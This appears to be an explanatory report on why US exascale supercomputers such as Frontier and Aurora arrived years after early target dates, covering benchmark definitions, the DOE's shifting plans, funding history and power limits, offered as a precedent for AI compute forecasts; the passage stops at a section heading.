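# Exascale supercomputer delays as a precedent for large compute milestones

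## What is an exascale computer, and when has one arrived?

An exascale computer is a supercomputer that performs at least 10^18 (a billion billion) floating-point operations per second, or one exaflop/s. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to show that speed on a public benchmark, in May 2022. The United States Department of Energy (DOE), which owns Frontier, had once planned for an exascale machine in 2018 and changed its official date several times before Frontier ran. Aurora, an Intel machine at the DOE's Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, was also first scheduled for 2018 and reached one exaflop/s in 2024.

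Exascale supercomputers are a natural precedent for AI clusters, the large sets of networked chips that train and run AI models. Owners of AI clusters also announce completion dates well in advance, and few other very large computing projects have both written promises from years ahead and results that outsiders can look up. The comparison requires careful definitions, because "an exaflop" can mean very different amounts of computing and a machine can "arrive" on any of several days spread over more than a year.

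### How the speed is measured

A floating-point operation, or flop, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation, as a run of digits plus an exponent. Using more bits (binary digits) for each number makes the arithmetic more precise. Scientific computing normally uses 64 bits, which gives about sixteen significant decimal digits, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines flop/s using only 64-bit additions and multiplications. From here on, exaflop/s refers to 64-bit arithmetic unless stated otherwise. According to the Department of Energy's *Launching a New Class of U.S. Supercomputing* (2022), everyone on Earth would have to do sums for nearly five years to match one second of an exascale machine's work.

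The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, lists the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a result on one benchmark, HPL (High Performance Linpack). HPL solves a dense system of N linear equations in N unknowns, in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program factors the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, from which the answer follows quickly. The owner may choose N, and usually makes it as large as the machine's memory allows. The reported speed is the number of operations the method needs, (2/3)N³ plus some smaller terms, divided by the running time. Because the operation count comes from this formula and is not measured during the run, TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out faster algorithms that would need fewer operations. It also rules out methods that solve the problem in low precision and then refine the answer.

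Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) report in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* that Aurora's record run solved a system of 28,773,888 equations. The coefficients alone fill about 6.6 petabytes at 8 bytes each, and the formula gives roughly 1.6 × 10^22 operations. Aurora ran at 1.012 exaflop/s, so the run must have taken a little under four and a half hours, and more than 9,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) had to keep working together throughout.

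That 1.012 exaflop/s is Aurora's Rmax, the highest speed it has reached on HPL, and the list ranks machines by Rmax. Rpeak is the calculated maximum, the number of operations all the chips could complete per second if they never waited for data. Aurora's Rpeak is 1.980 exaflop/s, so it reached 51 percent of its theoretical maximum on HPL. Part of the gap is because only 9,234 of the 10,624 nodes took part in the run. Those nodes reached about 59 percent of their own theoretical maximum, and the rest of the loss comes from moving data and waiting for it.

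Most of the arithmetic in such a machine happens on accelerators, usually GPUs (graphics processing units), which work alongside general-purpose processors. Each Frontier node has one AMD processor and four AMD GPUs. Each Aurora node has two Intel processors and six Intel GPUs. During HPL, Aurora's GPUs do the large matrix multiplications while its processors handle the steps in between and the network traffic.

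HPL is a generous test because its problem is regular, suits GPUs and barely depends on memory speed. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges this about its writers' own list. It reports that from 1993 to 2014, the application that won the yearly Gordon Bell Prize for scientific computing ran, on average, at half the HPL speed of that year's top machine. Other workloads run much slower. On HPCG, a benchmark whose sparse equations require fetching scattered data from memory, Frontier reaches 14.05 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), about 1 percent of its Rmax. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine with a third of Frontier's Rmax, reaches 16.00 petaflop/s.

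HPL is useful because its results can be compared across three decades and only a working machine can produce one. Strohmaier and colleagues chose measured values because vendors in the early 1990s were circulating "often outlandish" estimates for systems that did not run reliably or did not exist.

### The machines above the line

Five machines on the November 2026 list count as exascale. TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since June, so the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for the June list still hold. The last column shows gigaflops per watt (billions of operations per second for each watt drawn), the usual measure of energy efficiency.

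| Machine | Place | First listed at one exaflop/s | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | Livermore, California | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | May 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | May 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
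| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 |

JUPITER Booster is exactly at the exascale threshold, and TOP500 counts it as an exascale system. LineShine is the only one of the five without accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

Submission to the table is voluntary, so it omits machines whose owners don't submit results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories among those that run HPL without reporting the results. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports "several" unlisted Chinese exascale-class systems. Frontier was therefore the first machine with a public exascale HPL result, but possibly not the first to reach that speed. This matters little for the American delays because the DOE laboratories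 do submit results.

### Four events that can pass for arrival

A supercomputer enters service in stages. The cabinets arrive first, and technicians install them and connect the network. The team then gets the whole machine to run a single job. HPL is normally the first large job that people outside the project hear about. Formal acceptance follows when the machine passes the tests that the buyer and the supplier agreed on. The laboratory opens it fully to its scientific users only after acceptance, though a few teams may get access earlier.

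At Frontier these events stretched over more than a year. insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) dates delivery to November 2021. Oak Ridge then spent months tuning the network and other components so that all 74 cabinets could take part in one HPL run. A witness in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* recalls when the team had "a supercomputer on the floor but couldn't keep it running". The successful run, at 1.102 exaflop/s, came in May 2022, about six months after delivery. According to an August 2022 announcement in Printed Electronics Now (2022), acceptance and early science access were expected later that year, and full access at the beginning of 2023, some seven months after the HPL run.

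People close to the project use different ones of these dates. Holmen (2024), *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot*, a set of training slides, gives two dates for Frontier, neither of them a mistake. It places the machine at 2021 on a timeline of Oak Ridge's computers, and the next slide gives June 2022 for its HPL debut.

From here on, arrival means the first HPL result above one exaflop/s, unless the text names delivery or user access instead. The HPL date is public, it follows the same rules for every machine, and it requires most of the hardware to work at once, which a delivery date does not. But the TOP500 list comes out only twice a year, so laboratories work towards its deadlines, and a machine can post a qualifying score while much work on it remains. Aurora first appeared with 0.585 exaflop/s on 5,439 nodes, about half the system. *El Capitan Achieves Top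 Spot, Frontier and Aurora Follow Behind*, published by TOP500 when El Capitan took first place, still described Aurora's later score of 1.012 exaflop/s as preliminary. Scores also rise after arrival as engineers tune the software and bring in more of the hardware. Frontier's went from 1.102 to 1.206 and then 1.353 exaflop/s, but its arrival date remains that of the first score.

### Why an AI exaflop is a different unit

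Companies that build AI clusters also report performance in exaflops, and their figures are far higher than any in the table above. Part of the difference is that the largest AI sites contain many more chips than any listed supercomputer, but much of it comes from how the companies count exaflops.

Precision is the biggest factor. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin many simulations, so AI software does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and chip designers can fit many more low-precision arithmetic units in the same area of silicon. An "AI exaflop" is 10^18 of these low-precision operations per second.

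Goto and colleagues ran both HPL and HPL-MxP on Aurora. HPL-MxP poses the same sort of problem but allows mixed precision. The GPUs factor the equations mostly in a 16-bit format. The processors then use 64-bit arithmetic to calculate how far off the rough answer is, solve for a correction, and repeat until the answer is as accurate as HPL would have made it. The TOP500 rules forbid this shortcut for HPL. Aurora scored 11.64 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP with 9,500 nodes, and 1.012 exaflop/s on HPL with 9,234 nodes. Because 16-bit numbers take a quarter of the space, the team could also fit a system with twice as many equations. By the (2/3)N³ formula that is eight times the work, and it would have taken about three hours, less time than the smaller 64-bit problem.

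So the same machine is a one-exaflop/s computer or an eleven-exaflop/s computer, depending on the test. The ratio between the two scores also varies by machine. On the June 2026 list, Aurora's HPL-MxP score, which uses mixed precision, was 11.5 times its HPL score. The ratio was 8.4 for Frontier and only 3.6 for LineShine, which has no accelerators. It was 24.4 for CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan with Nvidia B200 chips, which ranks 21st by HPL and seventh by HPL-MxP. Converting between the two kinds of exaflop by a factor of ten could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction.

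HPL-MxP scores are measured, but the figure that a company announces for an AI cluster is more often a theoretical peak, the rated speed of one chip times the number of chips. This corresponds to Rpeak and makes no allowance for network delays or broken nodes. The difference between peak and measured speed has caused confusion even in 64-bit computing. In November 2022 the Department of Energy expected Aurora "to top 2 exaflops" and wrote that it would stay within 20 megawatts per exaflop. Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts, which is 19.5 megawatts per exaflop/s of Rpeak, just inside the limit, but 38 megawatts per exaflop/s of Rmax.

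Analysts who add up the world's AI capacity tend to measure it in H100-equivalents rather than flop/s. An H100-equivalent count is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI accelerator, that would match the capacity in question. This puts clusters with different chips on one scale, normally by comparing the chips' rated low-precision speeds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses this unit. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives Epoch's combined figure for the two biggest sites it follows, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, as 2,120,369 H100-equivalents. That figure measures installed hardware, not whether the chips have ever worked together on one job or how fast they would run if they did.

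Owners of AI clusters can run the HPL test on them if they choose. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100 GPUs, ranks seventh at 561.2 petaflop/s, against a theoretical peak of 846.8. But Tom's Hardware observes that the vast majority of new computing hardware never reaches the ranking, which is also relevant to the slowdown in the list's growth since about 2013. Most AI clusters therefore have no public test result to date their arrival by, and outsiders have to rely on events more like the delivery of Frontier's cabinets.

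### Promised dates and slips

Promised dates also carry different levels of commitment. The weakest is an aspiration, a date that officials or researchers name as a goal before anyone has approved a budget or chosen a builder. A project plan date is firmer because it belongs to the schedule of a funded program, though the agency can still revise it. The firmest is a contract date, which a named supplier has agreed to meet for a particular machine, usually with money at stake. A missed aspiration is much weaker evidence of poor execution than a missed contract date, since the aspiration may never have been funded.

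The slip is the time between the promised date and the actual date of the same event. HPCwire's *Ahead of Frontier’s Deployment This Year, 1.5-Cabinet Crusher Serves Science* (2022) gives Frontier's original schedule as deployment in the second half of 2021 and acceptance in 2022. Frontier was on time if deployment meant having the cabinets on the floor, but about five months late if it meant having a machine that could run at an exaflop/s.

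## How did the official date move from 2015 to 2022?

The 2015 date comes mainly from a research question that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) put to a group of computer scientists in 2007. The Department of Energy never promised an exascale machine for that year. It first set a date of 2018, then moved it to 2020, 2022 and 2023, before bringing a first machine forward to 2021. Frontier passed one exaflop/s in May 2022.

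Most of these dates had no budget to support them. The table lists each date with the body that set it, the level of commitment and the money available at the time.

| Stated | Date given | Who set it | Kind of date | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2015 | DARPA | Study question | A study contract |
| August 2007 | 2015 to 2019 | Three DOE laboratories | Aspiration | None |
| Spring 2010 | 2018 | Committee of DOE laboratories | Aspiration | Three early research calls |
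| By April 2013 | About 2020 | DOE headquarters | Aspiration | Research contracts with chip and computer makers |
| June 2013 | 2022 | DOE, reporting to Congress | Aspiration | None yet; at least $1 billion to $1.4 billion needed |
| November 2014 | 2023 | DOE headquarters | Draft project plan | Due to start in fiscal year 2016 |
| March 2017 | 2021 for a first machine, 2023 for the rest | Exascale Computing Project | Project plan | Cost range of $3.5 billion to $5.7 billion |
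| December 2020 | First hardware by September 30, 2021 | DOE headquarters | Agency goal, with suppliers under contract | Up to $1.8 billion for machines |

### Where 2015 came from

In spring 2007 the DOE's Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories held three "town hall" meetings, attended by about 450 people in total, on what scientists could do with exascale computers. No computer had yet reached even a petaflop/s. That August the organisers reported to the DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing. In *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment*, Simon, Stevens and Zacharia (2007) judged exascale systems "likely feasible by 2017±2", so 2015 was the earliest date in their range. They also set a stretch goal of 100 gigaflops per watt, enough to run an exaflop/s on 10 megawatts. None of the five exascale machines on the June 2026 list has reached that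 goal, and the most efficient reaches 63.3 gigaflops per watt.

The town halls were held to collect ideas for possible future research programs. There was no machine to order and no money to buy one, so the range from 2015 to 2019 was a loose aspiration, based on experts' guesses about what engineers might be able to do.

DARPA also asked about technology. It wanted to know what it would take to make computers a thousand times more capable by about 2015, at every size from a single chassis to a data center. Where existing trends would fall short, the participants had to name the obstacles and propose research to remove them. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) summarises the results of the studies, which ran from May 2007 to December 2010 under a contract with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The hardware group, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre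 Dame, published a report in 2008 that made the 2015 date well known, but the group concluded in the same report that the date was unlikely to be met. Kogge later told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, that this was mainly because the group's best forecast of the power draw was more than three times the goal.

### The name, and the plan for 2018

The word "exascale" was chosen to help win funding from Congress, according to Horst Simon of Berkeley Lab, one of the town hall organisers, in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon* (2013). He and his colleagues hadn't wanted to call their program an exascale initiative, because they thought the real difficulties were new chip designs, programming and power. Ray Orbach, who then headed the DOE's Office of Science, thought Congress would find the word easier to understand and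 support. In Simon's view, this turned a research program into a race to a fixed number. He pointed out that CERN called its project the Large Hadron Collider and not the "Higgs Boson Finder", so that it could succeed even if no Higgs boson was found. An exascale initiative that fell short of an exaflop/s would look like a failure whatever science it produced.

In December 2009, the Department of Energy (DOE) and its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), sponsored a workshop to identify the obstacles to building exascale computers by 2018, according to the DOE's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*.

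A steering committee from the DOE laboratories then worked 2018 into a draft plan, which Stevens, White and colleagues presented in spring 2010 in *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*. The plan proposed machines of 200 petaflop/s at 15 megawatts in 2015 and one exaflop/s at 20 megawatts in 2018, with scientific applications ready by 2020. The 2015 machines were meant to let programmers and chip designers develop software and hardware together before the final step. The committee called the targets "notional" and put the years 2015 and 2018 in quotation marks in its table.

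Both speeds were theoretical peaks (Rpeak), so a machine that exactly met the 2018 target would have scored below one exaflop/s on HPL. Oak Ridge's Summit, a 200-petaflop/s system by the same measure, arrived in 2018, three years after the committee's date for that speed. The committee had allowed three years between the two steps, and Frontier's cabinets arrived slightly more than three years after Summit, in the autumn of 2021. Nearly all of the delay therefore occurred before Summit, in the first half of the decade, although the DOE bought Summit through a program separate from this plan.

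Exascale received little money in those years. William Brinkman told the advisory committee that the budget request for fiscal year 2011 included an 8.1 percent increase for the DOE's computing research office, with extra money for exascale, according to the minutes (Department of Energy, 2010). In October 2010, *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, by Stevens, White and colleagues, described the plan as still "under consideration for a national initiative to begin in 2012", and the Department had issued three early calls for preliminary research. A year later, a committee's notional target of 2018 had become the Department's public goal, though Congress had not yet funded the initiative. *Exascale Research* (2011), a white paper from outside the Department, reports that the DOE "has announced the goal" of an exascale system at 20 megawatts in 2018,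 and adds that some specialists doubted that anyone could do it within the decade.

### Alliances that came and went

The DOE also lacked an organisation that could run such a program. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists the attempts to create one. An early attempt, Nexus/Plexus, tried to cover six research areas and never properly started. In 2010 the Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories formed the Scientific Partnership for Exascale Computing. Soon afterwards Argonne, Berkeley and Livermore formed their own group, ABLE. The laboratories then replaced both with a single group, E7.

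The Department made some progress at headquarters, where the Office of Science and the NNSA signed an agreement in April 2011 to coordinate their exascale work. In 2012 it started FastForward, which paid companies such as AMD and Intel for research on processors, memory and storage, and DesignForward, which paid for research by companies that assemble whole systems. The Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore laboratories also set up CORAL that year to jointly buy their next machines, which were Summit's generation, the one before exascale.

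None of this settled who was in charge. In August 2015, five years after the plan that targeted 2018, the program still had no management team dedicated to exascale. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (2015), written by a panel of outside reviewers, praises the two offices' joint leadership for setting out a vision. The first of its seven ranked recommendations is that the DOE create a second layer of management that works only on exascale and has a clear chain of command.

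### Three dates in 2013

The goal had become an exascale machine "in the 2020 time frame" by the time the DOE and the NNSA asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to examine the technical challenges. The DOE also asked how failing to carry out the initiative would affect national security and the economy.

JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) would have disappointed a department seeking funds. It recommended research on memory, energy and reliability instead of a 2020 machine, with intermediate targets of 1, 10 and then 100 petaflop/s, each within 5 megawatts. JASON thought a machine with a peak of one exaflop/s at 20 megawatts was likely to be possible in six to ten years, between 2019 and 2023, but expected it to have too little memory for many of the DOE's own programs. It foresaw no significant harm to national security if the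 DOE missed 2020.

Money was getting tighter at the same time. Automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, took effect in March 2013 and cut the Office of Science's budget by $245 million, or 5 percent. According to the meeting minutes of the Department of Energy (2013), no money was left for a second round of FastForward or for planning power upgrades. In May, Simon said in the TOP500 interview that Congress had "stopped us now with insufficient funding".

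In June 2013 the DOE gave Congress a new date of 2022. According to insideHPC's *DOE Report* (2013), the department estimated that a viable exascale computer by then would cost at least $1 billion to $1.4 billion, and warned that no American machine would appear unless federal agencies paid for the development. That month China's Tianhe-2 took first place on the TOP500 with a peak of 55 petaflop/s, twice that of Oak Ridge's Titan. Nextgov's *DOE appeal* (2013) reported in July that the DOE cited the Chinese lead when it asked for funds.

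But the Department still used 2020 in its own talks. In September four of its officials briefed the Secretary of Energy's advisory board. Kusnezov, Binkley and colleagues (2013), in *DOE Exascale Initiative*, begin with exascale "in the 2020 timeframe". Nine slides later they say there is no obvious path to it by then within a reasonable power limit, and on the next slide they promise usable systems "by early 2020s". So in the same year the DOE gave 2020, 2022 and the early 2020s as its date. An aspirational date can shift like this without a formal revision because there is no schedule to change.

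### The plan for 2023

The first document that looks like a schedule appeared in November 2014. Earlier that year, a task force of the Secretary's advisory board had recommended spending $3 billion over ten years on a system of 1 to 10 exaflop/s, as Roe reported in *Spend $3bn on exascale, report tells US Government*. HPCwire's *HPC Task Force Publishes Recommendations* (2014) described the supporting programs as "still in their formative stages", with funding just starting to arrive.

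The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Conceptual Design for an Exascale Computing Initiative* (2014) works back from a goal of deploying systems by 2023. All its milestones are in federal fiscal years, which begin the previous October:

- 2016: funding starts
- 2018: a prototype of a single node
- 2019: a prototype cabinet, and a joint request for bids from the laboratories
- 2022: a prototype of the exascale system
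- 2023: delivery of the first cabinets
- 2025: the initiative ends

The 2014 plan allowed up to a year for delivery and checkout of the full system and scheduled the benchmark runs for 2024, after acceptance. This points to arrival in 2024, roughly two years after Frontier arrived, but the plan also required a hundred-fold increase in sustained performance over Titan and over Livermore's Sequoia, not just an HPL score. Frontier was four years late only relative to the 2018 aspiration, not the first worked-out plan.

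The plan was still a draft, and the DOE could not set formal performance targets until it settled the budget. In its table of risks, the Department rated "insufficient funding" from either office as highly likely. If that happened, it would cut the scope or spread the cost of the machines over more years, so the plan already allowed for another delay.

Money then began to arrive. In February 2015 the White House asked Congress for more exascale funding in fiscal year 2016 (Trader, 2015, *Obama's 2016 Budget Boosts R&D, Exascale Funding*). CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems*, written around the time the Department briefed computer makers on the machines it wanted, puts that year's spending at nearly $300 million, with slightly more proposed for the next.

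### The Exascale Computing Project

The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) started in 2016 and finally put the work under a single management, with six laboratories as partners and a full-time director. It paid for applications, system software and research by hardware companies. The laboratories' computing centers ordered the machines with money from a separate budget.

As a formal DOE project, the ECP had to pass a series of approvals called critical decisions. The Department approved the need for the project in July 2016. In January 2017 it approved the general approach and a cost range of $3.5 billion to $5.7 billion, and released $694 million for vendor research and test systems, according to *The U.S. Exascale Computing Project* by Messina and Lee (2017), who directed the project. The June 2013 estimate of at least $1 billion to $1.4 billion was for a system without a large software program,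 so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Even so, the expected cost had grown several times over while the date was moving. In 2018 the DOE announced up to $1.8 billion more for the exascale machines.

The project's target was also easier than the 2014 plan's. Messina and Lee defined a "capable" exascale system as one with fifty times the performance of the 20-petaflop/s machines then in use, within 20 to 30 megawatts, and with no more than about one fault a week that users would notice. The 2014 plan had asked for a hundred-fold increase at about 20 megawatts. In 2015, the outside reviewers had advised the Department to treat the 20-megawatt limit as a flexible goal. Frontier now draws 24.6 megawatts, which is over the old limit but well within the new one.

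When the project first invited proposals from vendors in 2016, it aimed to have at least two machines delivered in 2023. The Next Platform noted at the time that the date had already moved from 2018 to 2020, and was now between 2023 and 2025.

### Why 2023 became 2021

By March 2017 the Department had added an earlier machine to the project's plan. Messina and Lee listed an initial exascale system "based on advanced architecture" for delivery in 2021. The capable systems were still due for delivery in 2022 and deployment in 2023. The new headline date was for the added machine, which did not have to meet the full definition of capable exascale. The overall project still ran through 2023 and included twelve months of spare time.

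Messina and Lee did not give a reason for the 2021 system. The most likely reason is competition with China. In the same talk, they said that China had held first place on the TOP500 since June 2013 and the top two places since November 2016, that it "vastly outspends the US on exascale", and that it planned prototypes of three different designs by the end of 2017. They also described the ECP's purpose as accelerating delivery. Another possible reason is that the technology had turned out to be less exotic than planners expected in 2008. Al Geist, the project's chief technology officer, told the Oak Ridge facility years later that exascale took "very incremental steps" and no special architecture. Frontier combined processors and GPUs, as Oak Ridge's Titan and Summit had, although it used AMD GPUs instead of Nvidia ones. That continuity would have made an earlier machine look feasible, but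 Geist was speaking when Frontier was nearly finished, so his remark is weak evidence of what the Department believed in early 2017.

Even after the project was approved, its schedule became firm only near the end. The DOE approved the ECP's cost and schedule baseline, the version against which auditors measure delays, on February 25, 2020. By December of that year, the DOE's *Agency Priority Goal Action Plan* (2020) committed it to begin deploying at least one exascale system by September 30, 2021. The plan defines deployment as receiving and installing hardware, so a machine could meet the goal without running anything. It also sets a milestone for April to June 2021 at which the supplier and the laboratory would both make a "go decision" on the first system, which gave them one formal opportunity to stop a few months before the hardware was due.

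### How much of the delay was late money?

In 2010 the laboratories wanted a national initiative to start in 2012 and a machine to arrive in 2018, six years later. In 2014 the DOE expected funding to start in fiscal year 2016 and the first cabinets to arrive in fiscal year 2023, seven years later. The start had moved by four years and the delivery by five, so on the planners' figures, roughly four-fifths of the delay came from starting late and one-fifth from a longer estimate of the work.

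Frontier's cabinets arrived about six years after fiscal year 2016 began in October 2015, which fits fairly well with the interval the laboratories had asked for in 2010.

The late start is best read as an upper limit on how much of the delay money explains. The calculation that Congress could have had an exascale machine in 2018 by paying in 2012 assumes that the six years depended only on research money, but DARPA's experts had already found that chips of the mid-2010s would use several times too much power. If exascale depended mostly on GPUs that Nvidia and AMD were improving for other customers, as Geist's account implies, earlier federal money would have improved the software but not brought the hardware much sooner. Officials and laboratory directors also had an interest in blaming Congress.

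### Japan, Europe and China

Funding fights in Washington were probably not the main cause of the delay, since Japan and Europe had steadier programs and also failed to reach an exaflop/s on time. The Chinese record is hard to check.

Japan met its 2020 date and its power target by settling for less than half an exaflop/s. Nextgov reported in 2013 that the Japanese government had recently put $1 billion into an exascale computer. By August 2015 the American reviewers were describing the planned successor to Japan's K computer as "pre-exascale", with a power target of 30 megawatts. That successor, Fugaku, came out of a program named Flagship 2020 and took first place on the TOP500 in June 2020. Its best HPL score is about 0.44 exaflop/s, at just under 30 megawatts. At that efficiency, an exaflop/s would have needed close to 70 megawatts.

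Europe's exascale effort started later and also ran late. In 2015 the reviewers found that its plans were "yet to crystalize", although Germany had steady funding of about 400 million euros for its large computers. The European Union set up a joint purchasing body, EuroHPC, in 2018 and hoped for exascale machines in 2022 or 2023. JUPITER Booster reached one exaflop/s in November 2025, two to three years later than hoped.

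China may have come closest to its target. Its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 called for an exascale computer by 2020, and press reports said that two Chinese machines passed one exaflop/s on HPL in spring 2021. If so, China was only months late and beat Frontier by about a year. That would support the view that money mattered, since Messina and Lee had thought China was spending far more than the United States. But the owners never submitted results, and nobody outside can confirm the speed, the date or the power the machines drew. China's first exascale system on the public list, LineShine, appeared in June 2026, but the country may have had the capability for five years before it chose to publish a result.

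## Why was an exaflop out of reach within 20 megawatts by 2018?

The DOE wanted an exascale computer by 2018 that ran on 20 megawatts, and more money in 2012 would not have been enough to get it. Summit, the fastest computer of 2018, would have needed more than 60 megawatts to reach one exaflop/s. Engineers first met the limit four years later, with the chips in Frontier. But the limit was a choice about cost, and a buyer willing to exceed it might have had an exascale computer in 2018.

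### The arithmetic of 20 megawatts

An exaflop machine limited to 20 megawatts can use only 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, because it has 20 million joules each second for 10^18 operations. That is equivalent to 50 gigaflops per watt. JASON's 2013 report gave the rule that every picojoule per operation adds one megawatt to an exascale design. The 20 picojoules have to cover fetching numbers from memory and moving data between chips as well as the arithmetic.

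DARPA had asked for an exaflop/s within 20 megawatts and 500 racks, and the DOE laboratories used the same power figure in their 2010 plan. The main argument for 20 megawatts was the electricity bill, not a physical limit, and JASON described it as a typical load for a large modern data center. Al Geist of the Exascale Computing Project told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that a 600-megawatt machine would cost more than $600 million a year to run, or about $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, running a 20-megawatt machine for five years would cost about $100 million. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from 2010, lists three constraints "for the purposes of discussion": a purchase price under $200 million, power under 20 megawatts, and delivery in 2018. It leaves the rest of the design open.

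Oak Ridge's Titan shows how far the technology of 2012 was from that target. According to The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told*, Titan ran HPL at almost 18 petaflop/s on a little more than 8 megawatts. The article multiplied the power by 18 and concluded that an exascale Titan would draw 144 megawatts, but an exaflop/s is about 56 times Titan's speed, so the correct figure is about 450 megawatts. The article's estimate of a $450 million yearly electricity bill fits the corrected figure at Geist's price.

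The table does the same sum for later machines.

| Machine | HPL speed (petaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt | Copies needed for one exaflop/s | Power of those copies (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, 2012 | about 18 | just over 8 | 2.2 | 56 | about 450 |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 30 | about 525 |
| Summit, 2018 | about 149 | about 10 | 14.7 | 6.7 | about 67 |
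| Frontier, May 2022 | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 0.9 | about 19 |

The Tianhe-2 figures come from *Top Ten Exascale Research Challenges* (2014), a report by ASCAC, the DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing. ASCAC put the leading machines of the time at 2 to 4 gigaflops per watt and concluded that efficiency had to improve at least tenfold. Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia estimated that it had to improve more than twentyfold. The higher estimate is better if the starting point is Titan or Tianhe-2.

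At its debut, Frontier drew slightly more than 20 megawatts but ran slightly faster than one exaflop/s, so it used about 19 picojoules per operation, or 19 megawatts per exaflop/s. *A Decade of Design To Reach Exascale for ModSim* (Geist, 2022) gives a lower figure of 14.5 megawatts per exaflop/s by dividing Frontier's maximum power of 29 megawatts by its theoretical peak of 2 exaflop/s. Both figures are within the limit of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s.

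Scaling up a smaller machine's power use tends to give too low an estimate for a large one, because efficiency falls as machines grow. Geist reports that a 128-node test system with Frontier's hardware ran HPL at 19.2 petaflop/s on 309 kilowatts, or 62 gigaflops per watt. Fifty-seven copies of it would have matched Frontier's score on about 17.7 megawatts, but Frontier needed 21.1 megawatts.

### The 2008 study and its paper design

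Peter Kogge's group had 22 members from universities, government bodies and companies such as Intel, IBM and Cray. It met more than ten times in the second half of 2007 (Kogge 2009, *Exascale Computing*). The members first recorded the speed and efficiency of existing computers and how they expected important applications to grow. They then extended the industry's published roadmaps for chips, memory, networks and packaging to 2015. They used these projections to draft "strawman" designs, rough plans meant to expose problems, and checked each one against DARPA's limits.

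Two of the strawman designs were evolutionary. One used successors of ordinary commercial processors, and the other used simpler custom chips like those in IBM's Blue Gene machines. Kogge concluded that this kind of progress would reach exascale "at best 2020ish", with limited memory.

In *The Tops in Flops*, Kogge (2011) explains why the group then tried a design from scratch. In 2008, arithmetic circuits used about 70 picojoules per operation, and the group expected this to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade, well within the 20 that 20 megawatts allowed for an exaflop. But each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so a computer has to move almost 200 bits, often several times, between memory, chips, boards and racks. Kogge estimated that, including this data movement, a conventional exascale machine in 2015 would use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation,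 or 1 to 10 gigawatts in total. That was too pessimistic for HPL, on which Titan needed only about 450 picojoules per operation in 2012. But HPL moves relatively little data per operation, and Kogge was also thinking of programs that move much more.

Bill Dally, then at Stanford and later Nvidia's chief scientist, did most of the work on the new design. Its chips ran at 0.5 volts, where the standard was about 1 volt. The energy of switching a circuit is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three-quarters of the energy. The price is slower chips that make more errors. Dally made up for the lost speed with numbers:

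- Each chip had 742 simple processor cores running at 1.5 gigahertz, with four arithmetic units per core, for a peak of about 4.5 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s).
- Each chip also had 16 memory chips attached directly to it, to shorten the distance that data traveled.
- A rack held 384 of these modules, and 583 racks made an exaflop/s.

The whole machine would have drawn 67 megawatts, at 14.9 gigaflops per watt, and that estimate was optimistic. The design had only 3.6 petabytes of memory. Kogge wrote that the group had assumed programs would rarely fetch data from distant memory, and that a later study put the likely power closer to 500 megawatts. The 67 megawatts was also for an exaflop/s of theoretical peak performance. Summit reaches about three-quarters of its peak on HPL, and at that ratio the design would have needed around 90 megawatts for an exaflop/s on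 the benchmark.

Accounts of the 2008 study give widely different power figures because they describe different designs. The Oak Ridge facility reports more than 600 megawatts for a machine built from parts available in 2008, and more than 150 megawatts for a stripped-down machine built from parts expected in 2015. Geist's slides give a range of 150 to 500 megawatts. All of these figures are at least three times DARPA's limit.

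### Which of the four obstacles were real

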